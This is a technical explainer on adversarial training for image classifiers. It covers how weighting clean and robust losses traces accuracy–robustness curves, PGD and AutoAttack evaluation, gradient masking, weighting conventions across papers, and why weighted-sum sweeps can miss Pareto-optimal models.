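# Mixing clean and robust losses to trace accuracy–robustness curves in adversarial training

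## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and why they pull apart

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep giving the right label when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. It usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. A common way to choose how much of that accuracy to give up is to train several models on a weighted average of two losses, one on ordinary inputs and one on attacked inputs, using a different weight for each model. Plotting each model's accuracy on ordinary inputs against its accuracy on attacked inputs traces an accuracy–robustness curve.

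A classifier here is a function with adjustable parameters θ, usually a neural network. It takes an input x, such as the 3,072 numbers that make up a small colour photograph, and gives a score z_k to each possible label k. The label with the highest score is the prediction. Training requires a smoother measure than whether the prediction is correct, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. To compute it, the scores are converted into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the loss is −log p_y, where y is the true label. The loss is 0.11 when the true label has probability 0.9, and 4.6 when it has probability 0.01. Ordinary training adjusts θ to reduce the average of this clean loss. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the trained model classifies correctly.

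### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The allowed changes form a perturbation set, which contains every change δ whose size in a chosen norm is at most a radius ε. Work on images mostly uses the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or about 3 per cent of the range.

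Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why small input changes can have a large effect on linear models. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. For networks, they proposed an attack on the same principle, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

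Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the robust loss, the loss on the worst input within the radius. Finding that input is the attacker's job, and choosing θ to make its loss small is the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice an approximate attack stands in for the maximum. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a single update:

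x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here α is the step size and Π brings the result back into the allowed region.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trains with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten PGD steps. For each image, the attack starts from a random point inside the allowed region. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and keeps only the sign. If a pixel value starts 3/255 above the original and its gradient sign is positive, the first step raises it to 5/255 above the original. Every other pixel also moves 2/255, up or down according to its own sign. The attack computes a fresh gradient at the new image, and if the sign is still positive, the pixel rises to 7/255. A third step up would reach 9/255, which exceeds ε, so the projection sets the pixel to 8/255. It may stay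 there or come back down, depending on later gradients. After ten steps, training updates θ on the loss of the altered image as though it were an ordinary example.

PGD could in principle miss an input with a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient attacks on those networks would not find much higher losses, but it doesn't guarantee the same for other networks.

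Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, depends on the attack used. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a thousand leaves its predictions unchanged, but the probability of the predicted label goes to 1 and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network seems robust, which is an example of gradient masking.

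Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One maximizes the cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The other two attacks are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that moves the input across the decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An input counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but two, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten points.

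### A distribution on which the two accuracies conflict

A model's robust accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut the clean error of a network on handwritten digits from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent.

On photographs, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 92.2 per cent clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy at 8/255. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 41.9 per cent and lowered clean accuracy to 79.6 per cent. Methods have improved a good deal since, and a top CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench has 93.68 per cent clean and 73.71 per cent robust accuracy at that radius. But robust models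 still tend to have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average clean deficit of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 17.5 on the harder CIFAR-100. About half of the matches across the benchmark are only to a similar architecture. With exact matches alone, the two deficits are 7.9 and 14.0 points.

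Tsipras and colleagues explain the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy with an artificial problem simple enough to work out by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Their example uses p = 0.95 and η of at least 3/√d. The calculations below use p = 0.9 and η = 2/√d so that no percentage is close to 0 or 100.

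Let d be 10,000, so that η is 0.02. A single weak feature then barely predicts the label, since its sign matches the label 50.8 per cent of the time. The average of all d weak features has mean 0.02y and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so zero is two standard deviations from the mean. Taking the sign of the average therefore gives 97.7 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for the strong feature.

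Suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.04. Subtracting 0.04y from each weak feature changes its mean from 0.02y to −0.02y. The average now has the wrong sign as often as it previously had the right one, and accuracy falls to 2.3 per cent. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.04 cannot change its sign, and a model that uses it alone scores 90 per cent with or without the attack.

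In a linear classifier with the same numbers, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds an average of 0.02 to the margin in favour of the right label, and each unit on the strong feature adds 0.8. An attack subtracts 0.04 per unit of weight on either, so weight on the weak features helps on clean inputs but hurts under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, when η is at least 4/√d. Ordinary training relies on the weak features and reaches above 99 per cent clean accuracy but below 1 per cent robust accuracy, while adversarial training puts no weight on them and reaches p on both measures.

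They also prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attacker. With p = 0.9 the limit is 9δ, so a classifier with 95 per cent clean accuracy has at most 45 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 99 per cent clean accuracy has at most 9 per cent. More data does not raise this limit, because the theorem concerns the distribution itself.

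### Is the conflict inherent?

Clean and robust accuracy conflict on that distribution, and it is easy to build others where they do. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a line into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no clean errors, but an attacker can push every point into the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, and no attack can change its answer. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in its setting, adversarial training leaves a fixed excess of clean error even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

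Such examples give no reason to think that photographs behave the same way, and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that they do not. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, while two attacks of radius 0.031 can together close a gap of only 0.062. The attacker's regions around differently labelled images therefore never meet, so some function classifies every training image correctly under every allowed attack. These regions do meet in the toy distribution, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the normal distributions have infinite tails. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which generalize poorly from training images to test images.

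This is a good reply to the claim that the classes overlap, but it proves less than it seems to. The classifier in their proof assigns each image to the nearest class, which requires the complete set of possible cats, dogs and so on, and nobody has that set. They grant that measurements on a sample do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. In a small human study that also weakens the reply, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10 per cent of the images AutoAttack produced against their best model no longer fitted their original labels. If that is right, some of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy at 8/255 comes from the choice of perturbation set, and no training method will remove that part.

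Other researchers attribute the conflict to the data or the model. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that in a simple setting robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm. Preetum Nakkiran has argued that the conflict appears when the class of models is too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, support that view for two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. Under mild conditions on the data, the decision boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times √ε of the boundary of the most accurate one, or a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth. This result limits the distance between the boundaries but doesn't directly limit the loss of accuracy.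 Their version for finite data also needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which makes it impractical for photographs.

These positions contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Some data distributions make a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy unavoidable, but the distribution probably explains only part of the tradeoff observed on CIFAR-10. Someone whose dataset, architecture and budget are fixed still faces the full tradeoff.

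### Two points on a plot

On a plot with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and robust accuracy on the vertical axis, the toy problem's model that averages the weak features is at the bottom right, at (97.7, 2.3). The model that uses the strong feature is at the top left, at (90, 90). Neither model is better on both measures, and someone who expects occasional attacks might well want a model between the two.

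One family of such models divides the average of the weak features by its standard deviation, adds a number T if the strong feature is +1 or subtracts T if it is −1, and takes the sign of the result. A larger T gives the strong feature more weight.

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features only (T = 0) | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| T = 0.5 | 98.8% | 6.1% |
| T = 2 | 95.0% | 45.0% |
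| T = 3 | 91.6% | 75.7% |
| Strong feature only | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The rule with T = 0.5 beats plain averaging on both measures, so averaging is not Pareto optimal, meaning that another available model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The rule with T = 2 reaches the 45 per cent ceiling, to the precision shown.

These rules were easy to write down because we knew which feature was the strong one. Nobody can sort the features of a photograph classifier that way, but we can change the training objective. Training on the clean loss alone leads to one point on the accuracy–robustness curve, and training on the robust loss alone leads to another. The obvious way to try to reach a chosen point between them is to train on a weighted average of the two losses.

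## The weighted loss and what one training step does

For one labelled input, the mixed loss is

(1 − λ) · clean + λ · robust

where the weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of this quantity over the training set. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and λ = 1 gives the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. Collecting the terms in λ gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

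clean + λ · (robust − clean)

The bracketed term is the damage, the amount by which the attacker can raise the loss on that input. It is never negative, just as robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. λ is the weight given to damage relative to clean loss. If a change to the parameters raises the average clean loss by 0.01, it lowers the weighted loss only if it reduces the average damage by more than 0.02 at λ = 0.5, or by more than 0.1 at λ = 0.1.

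In this form the clean loss keeps its full weight whatever λ is, so clean errors count even in pure adversarial training. Damage alone would be a bad objective, because a useless model that gives every label the same probability on every input would have zero damage.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) makes clear that in practice the bracketed term includes only the damage that the attack finds, which is a lower bound on the true damage. If the attack is weak, training penalizes only part of the damage.

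### One training step

Each step works on a minibatch, a small random sample of the training set. With the parameters θ held fixed, PGD looks for a bad perturbation of each image. The weight λ plays no part in this search, since the clean loss doesn't depend on the perturbation. The step then computes the clean loss on the original images and the robust loss on the attacked copies, and takes the gradient of each with respect to θ. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, write the combined gradient as (1 − λ)g_c + λg_a, where g_c comes from the clean loss and g_a from the robust loss. The update moves θ against this average:

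θ_new = θ − η · [ (1 − λ)g_c + λg_a ]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step length. The attacked copies were the worst inputs for the old parameters, so the next step makes new ones. With a ten-step attack, each update needs ten gradients with respect to the pixels and two with respect to the parameters. Ordinary training needs one gradient per update, so a mixed step takes roughly twelve times as much computation. A sweep of λ requires this extra computation for every model on the curve.

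Logistic regression is simple enough to do a whole step by hand. It is a linear classifier for two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, with a coefficient vector w and a bias b. Its margin is m = y(w·x + b), and its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their one-step attack is exact for this model. It lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The mixed loss is therefore

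(1 − λ) · log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ · log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁))

This example uses x = (1, 0.1), y = +1, w = (1, 2), no bias and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2. As in the toy problem of the previous section, one feature is strong and the other is weak, and the attacker can change the weak one by up to twice its size.

| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0.1) | (0.8, −0.1) |
| Margin | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Loss | 0.263 | 0.437 |
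| Gradient for the strong feature's coefficient | −0.231 | −0.283 |
| Gradient for the weak feature's coefficient | −0.023 | +0.035 |

The attack raises the loss from 0.263 to 0.437, so the damage is 0.174. Each gradient is −y times the input, multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, which is 0.231 on the clean input and 0.354 on the attacked one. Both gradients are negative for the strong feature, so the update raises its coefficient at every λ. For the weak feature they have opposite signs, because the attack changes its value from 0.1 to −0.1. The weighted gradients cancel when (1 − λ) · 0.0231 = λ · 0.0354, which gives λ ≈ 0.395. The step increases the model's reliance on the weak feature when λ is below that value and reduces it when λ is above.

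The crossover depends on the current model as well as the data. At w = (3, 2), where the model is more confident, the crossover falls to about 0.28. The gradient on an input shrinks as its margin grows, and the clean input has the larger margin, so its gradient shrinks first. So λ = 0.5 doesn't give the clean and attacked inputs equal influence on the update, and in this example the attacked input's share grows as training goes on.

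A trade-off between clean and robust loss shows up in where training settles over a whole dataset, and a single step on one example can easily fail to reveal it. With a learning rate of 1, a step at λ = 0 lowers the clean loss from 0.263 to 0.214. A step at λ = 1 lowers it further, to 0.205, even though the clean loss has no weight in that step. This happens because the attacked gradient is longer (0.286 against 0.233) and most of it goes into raising the strong feature's coefficient, which helps on both the clean and attacked inputs.

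Goodfellow and colleagues compared the term ε‖w‖₁ to an L1 penalty, a standard way to keep a linear model's coefficients small. An L1 penalty is added to the loss, whereas this term is inside the logarithm and its effect fades once the margin is large. The damage this term measures can be large. Their ordinarily trained logistic regression misclassified 1.6 per cent of handwritten 3s and 7s without an attack, and 99 per cent under an attack of radius 0.25, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

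### Is the gradient at the attacked input the right one?

The attacked input depends on θ, but the step treats it as a constant when computing g_a. In the example above, this makes no difference, because differentiating the formula with ε‖w‖₁ gives the same gradient as plugging in the fixed point (0.8, −0.1). For networks, Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem, a classical result about the derivatives of a maximum, to argue that the gradient at the worst input gives a direction that lowers the robust loss. They acknowledged that the theorem's assumptions don't hold exactly for networks with kinks, or for attacks that only approximate the maximum, and relied on experiments in which the robust loss fell steadily.

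*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to that use of the theorem. A step against the gradient at an optimal attack can raise the robust loss, however small the learning rate. This can happen when several attacks tie for the highest loss. For example, with x = (0.3, 0.1), y = +1, w = (1, 0) and the same radius of 0.2, the weak feature has a coefficient of zero, so the attacker gets the same loss from any value of it between −0.1 and 0.3. If the attack returns 0.3, the update raises the weak coefficient three times as much as the strong one. The attacker then switches the weak feature to −0.1, and at a learning rate of 1 the worst-case margin drops from 0.1 to about 0.09, whereas raising only the strong coefficient would have increased it.

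Latorre and colleagues built a corrected update that made faster early progress on CIFAR-10. But they report that standard PGD training still does better on the usual networks, which have ReLU units and batch normalization, and that current theory cannot explain why. Although the argument is flawed, people can keep using the simple gradient for most practical purposes.

### How the weight began as a guess

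Szegedy and others had trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples before 2014, but their slow attack made extensive experiments difficult. Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle with a one-step attack. Their loss gave a weight α to the clean term and 1 − α to the attacked term, and they set α = 0.5 in every experiment. They wrote that other values might work better, but that their initial guess did well enough that they saw no need to explore.

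They mainly wanted to lower clean error and used the attacked examples as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training set too closely. This setting reduced the error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14 per cent. With it, the error averaged 0.782 per cent over five runs. Adversarial training also reduced the error rate under the one-step attack at radius 0.25 from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but the model's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size barely affected robustness, with error rates under attack of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent for two versions of the noise.

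Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using a network called Inception v3. They controlled the number of attacked images and the weight of each one separately. In a minibatch of m images, they replaced k with attacked versions and gave each of those a relative weight r:

loss = [ sum over the m − k clean images + r · (sum over the k attacked images) ] / (m − k + rk)

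They used batches of m = 32 images, attacked k = 16 of them, and gave each attacked image a weight of r = 0.3 relative to a clean one. The attacked half carried 4.8 of the 20.8 units of total weight, so the effective λ was 0.23. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4 to 77.6 per cent, while accuracy under a one-step attack at 8/255 rose from 27.2 to 74.5 per cent.

They also varied k, which produced an early version of an accuracy–robustness curve. The effective weights below assume r stayed at 0.3 throughout. The attack is again one-step at 8/255.

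| Attacked images out of 32 | Effective λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.2% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 0.09 | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| 16 | 0.23 | 77.6% | 76.1% |
| 24 | 0.47 | 77.1% | 76.2% |
| 32 | 1 | 76.3% | 75.9% |

A weight of 0.04 appears to add more than 40 points of robustness with no loss of clean accuracy, which is suspicious. When Kurakin and colleagues also tested the network from their main experiment against iterative attacks, the robustness disappeared. At 8/255, its accuracy under one iterative attack was 3.0 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for an ordinary network. Under another, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network, at 23.5 per cent against 26.4.

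Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. When training uses a one-step attack, the attacked loss can become small because the network is robust, or because the loss surface has become so curved near each image that a single gradient step no longer finds a damaging perturbation. The second, known as gradient masking, had happened in the ImageNet network. The average cosine similarity between the perturbations from one-step and multi-step attacks was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and only 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. One-step perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network itself fooled it 26.6 per cent of the time, while those computed on a different, undefended network fooled it 36.3 per cent of the time, even though an attack with full access to a model should do better than one transferred from another model.

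Changing λ wouldn't have fixed this, because the damage it multiplied was badly mismeasured. Kurakin and colleagues had even measured negative damage. When they trained and tested with the original one-step attack, accuracy at 8/255 was 88.7 per cent on attacked images and 76.6 per cent on clean ones. That attack uses the true label, and it was leaving traces of that label in the images. They avoided the problem in their main experiments by using an attack that targets the label the model gives the lowest probability.

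### What changed afterwards

Mądry and colleagues replaced the one-step attack with PGD and dropped the clean term, so that λ = 1. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3 per cent clean accuracy, and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Networks they trained against the one-step attack at that radius had no real robustness to PGD. They also needed large networks, because small ones trained against PGD on MNIST sometimes predicted the same digit for every image. Kurakin and colleagues had tried iterative attacks during training without any benefit, and suspected that much larger models might be necessary.

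According to Wang, Chen and colleagues' *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020), pure adversarial training then became the default for PGD. They put the clean term back for a different reason from Goodfellow's. A user may need a particular level of clean or robust accuracy that the default doesn't provide, and λ had become a way to choose a point on the accuracy–robustness curve.

Some methods set the balance by sampling instead. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws a training radius at random, with zero (a clean image) more likely than the other values. On average this has the same effect as a larger weight on the clean loss. Doubling the coefficient that controls the clean share raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.08 to 92.77 per cent for a ResNet-18, and from 94.19 to 94.56 per cent for a larger WideResNet. Robust accuracy at 8/255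 fell from 48.27 to 46.63 per cent for the WideResNet but rose from 43.45 to 44.85 per cent for the ResNet-18, so a small change in the balance doesn't always trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

### Converting between conventions

Papers differ in which loss they weight, and often use the letter λ for opposite things. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) multiplies the robust loss by its weight and leaves the clean loss unweighted. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) and *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) multiply the clean loss instead. A published weight of 4 can therefore mean λ = 0.8 or λ = 0.2. A weight of 1 means an even mixture in all three papers, but no clean loss in Wang and colleagues' convention.

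The table writes a for the published weight, except where a paper's formula needs other letters.

| Source | Published form | λ as used here |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | α · clean + (1 − α) · robust | 1 − α |
| Kurakin and colleagues | k of m images attacked, relative weight r | rk / (m − k + rk) |
| Wang and colleagues; Xue and colleagues | (1 − a) · clean + a · robust | a |
| *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* | clean + a · robust | a / (1 + a) |
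| Javanmard and colleagues | a · clean + robust | 1 / (1 + a) |
| *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* | robust, on selected images only, + a · clean | 1 / (1 + a), approximately |
| *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* | clean image with probability p | 1 − p, spread over several radii |

TRADES, a popular method from Zhang and colleagues, does not correspond exactly to any value of λ, because its penalty compares the model's predictions on the clean and attacked images without using the label. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, gives this penalty a weight of 6, which is the usual recommendation for CIFAR-10 but is not equivalent to λ = 6/7.

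Weights that are evenly spaced in one convention are unevenly spaced in another. With clean + a · robust, the values a = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 correspond to λ = 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.86. A sweep over these values covers less than half of λ's range from 0 to 1 and includes none below 0.50.

### Rescaling the loss changes the training

The forms in the table also differ in overall scale. The sum clean + a · robust equals (1 + a) times the normalized mixture with λ = a/(1 + a). Because 1 + a is a positive constant, the same model parameters minimize both losses. Training can still give different results, because it runs for a limited time with settings that don't automatically adjust to the scale of the loss.

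Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplying the loss by c multiplies every gradient by c, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by c. Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, write out the update with this term and warn that scaling the cross-entropy is then no longer equivalent to scaling the learning rate. With decay strength ρ and gradient g, a loss that is c times larger gives

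θ_new = θ − ηρθ − ηcg = θ − (cη)(ρ/c)θ − (cη)g

This is the update for the original loss with a learning rate of cη and a decay strength of ρ/c. For example, if a = 4, then c = 5, and a run with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005 is the same as a run on the normalized loss with a learning rate of 0.5 and a decay strength of 0.0001. The minimum also moves, because weight decay in SGD amounts to adding (ρ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, and that penalty now has a fifth of the weight relative to the loss. Someone who sweeps a from 1 to 9 and changes nothing else also varies the effective learning rate fivefold, and can't tell how much of the movement along the curve comes from the balance between the losses.

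The effect of multiplying the loss by a constant depends on the optimizer. *Adam* (2014) introduced a method that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the constant cancels and the step length stays the same. If the penalty (ρ/2)‖θ‖² is part of the loss, it still loses influence when the rest of the loss grows. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) separates the decay from the gradient step. In the resulting variant, AdamW, a constant factor has essentially no effect on the gradient step or the decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) also notes that an L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent for unmodified SGD but not for Adam.

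Dividing the loss by the total weight, as Kurakin and colleagues did, removes the constant factor under any optimizer, but the gradient's length can still vary with λ. In the logistic regression example, it grows from 0.233 at λ = 0 to 0.286 at λ = 1 even after this division, so the best learning rate for one end of a sweep may not be the best for the other.

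## Which trade-offs a sweep of the weight can and cannot reach

Each setting of a network's parameters gives an average clean loss c and an average robust loss r over the training set, which we can plot as a point (c, r). Lower is better on both axes. At weight λ, the loss to minimize is (1 − λ)c + λr, and sweeping λ gives a series of these points. To work out which points a sweep can reach, we assume for now that training finds the exact minimum and that the attack finds the true worst case.

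### What a sweep guarantees

For any λ strictly between 0 and 1, the model that minimizes the mixed loss is Pareto optimal in the two losses. Both weights are positive, so a model that was at least as good on both losses and better on one would have a lower mixed loss, and the first model would not be the minimizer. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani et al., 2022) gives this proof for any number of losses. The proof fails at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where one weight is zero. At λ = 0, two models with a clean loss of 0.2 tie even if their robust losses are 2.8 and 5, and training may return either one.

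Raising λ also moves the minimizer in only one direction. Let (c₁, r₁) be the minimizer at λ₁ and (c₂, r₂) the minimizer at a larger weight λ₂. Each model is the best at its own weight:

(1 − λ₁)c₁ + λ₁r₁ ≤ (1 − λ₁)c₂ + λ₁r₂

(1 − λ₂)c₂ + λ₂r₂ ≤ (1 − λ₂)c₁ + λ₂r₁

Adding the two inequalities and collecting terms gives

(λ₂ − λ₁) · [(r₂ − c₂) − (r₁ − c₁)] ≤ 0

Since λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, the damage r − c cannot rise as λ rises. If the clean loss fell, the robust loss would have to fall by at least as much. The second model would then have lower clean and robust losses than the first, which is impossible because the first is the best at λ₁. If the robust loss rose, the clean loss would have to rise by at least as much, and the first model would beat the second at λ₂, where the second is the best. So as λ rises, the minimizer's clean loss cannot fall and its robust loss cannot rise.

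Neither proof needs the losses to be smooth or convex. The idea is old in operations research. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* applies it to Lagrange multipliers, which penalize breaking a constraint much as λ penalizes damage. According to the paper, the method is "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true one, but it doesn't find a solution to every problem.

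### Models that no weight selects

A sweep can also miss Pareto-optimal models. Suppose only three models are available, with clean and robust losses of (0.2, 2.8) for A, (0.7, 2.1) for B and (1.0, 1.4) for C. Their mixed losses are as follows.

| λ | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.08 | A |
| 0.364 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.15 | A and C |
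| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.20 | C |
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.10 | 1.40 | C |

B is Pareto optimal, since A has a higher robust loss and C has a higher clean loss. But A has a lower mixed loss than B whenever λ is below 0.417, and C has a lower one whenever λ is above 0.3, so no value of λ selects B. The minimizer switches directly from A to C at λ = 4/11, or about 0.364. A sweep therefore misses B even when it is the right choice, as it is for someone who needs a clean loss of at most 0.7 and a robust loss below 2.5.

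On a plot of robust loss against clean loss, points with the same mixed loss lie on a straight line with slope −(1 − λ)/λ. Minimizing the mixed loss is equivalent to sliding this line up from the bottom left until it first touches an available model. That model must be on the lower convex hull, the boundary a string would follow if pulled tight around the bottom-left side of all the points. Here the hull includes the straight line from A to C. At B's clean loss of 0.7, that line is at a robust loss of 1.925, while B's robust loss is 2.1, so no λ selects B.

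If B's robust loss were 1.9, B would be just below the line and a sweep could select it, but only for λ between 0.357 and 0.375. A sweep in steps of 0.1 would still jump from A to C. Where the Pareto front (the loss pairs of all the Pareto optimal models) is nearly straight, a tiny change in the weight moves the minimizer a long way. *PINNverse* (2025), a paper on fitting differential equations with neural networks, cites this sensitivity as one reason it is hard to pick a trade-off by setting weights. A jump in a measured curve may therefore come from a coarse grid, which can be checked by training at a few more weights around the jump.

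Trying more weights does not help cover a concave front. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019) tested 100 random weightings on a synthetic problem with a concave front, and these could not cover it. Their method restricts each run to a different range of ratios between the losses, and ten runs gave widely spread solutions.

Another way to reach B is to minimize the larger of the two weighted losses, max{(1 − λ)c, λr}, instead of their sum. At λ = 0.25 this is 0.70 for A, 0.525 for B and 0.75 for C, so B has the smallest value. *GaussianPSL* (2025) describes this as the Chebyshev objective and notes that each Pareto optimal solution has a weight that reaches it, whatever the shape of the front. That weight isn't known in advance, so this objective needs a sweep too.

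### Convex losses and neural networks

The front has no dents if both losses are convex functions of the parameters. Convexity means that averaging two parameter settings gives a loss no higher than the average of their losses. If A and C were settings of such a model, averaging their parameters would give a clean loss of at most 0.6 and a robust loss of at most 2.1, which beats B. The same argument works for any other weighted average of two settings, so every Pareto optimal model minimizes the mixed loss at some λ from 0 to 1. The range has to include 0 and 1 because some models, such as the one with the lowest clean loss, may be minimizers only there.

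The logistic regression from the previous section qualifies. Its loss is convex in the coefficients for any fixed input, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so its robust loss is also convex. For linear regression, one can even write down the whole curve exactly. *SURF* (2026) extends the guarantee to problems that become convex after a change of variables.

Neural network losses are not convex in the network's parameters. Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its predictions unchanged, but averaging the original and reordered parameters usually gives a much worse network. *PINNverse* describes Pareto fronts with both convex and concave stretches as typical for neural networks.

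Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out when weighted sums can reach the whole front for a simple non-convex model. Their network has two linear layers and learns k regression tasks from the same inputs. The first layer maps each input to q numbers shared by all tasks, and each task has its own output weights. If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest possible loss at the same time, so the front is a single point. If q is smaller, the tasks must share limited capacity, and lowering one task's loss can raise another's.

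With q = 1, the achievable combinations of losses form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. A weighted sum can select a point on a smooth surface only if the weight vector is perpendicular to the surface at that point. Where two surfaces cross, the two perpendicular directions can differ, and then no weighting selects the crossing point, even if it is Pareto optimal.

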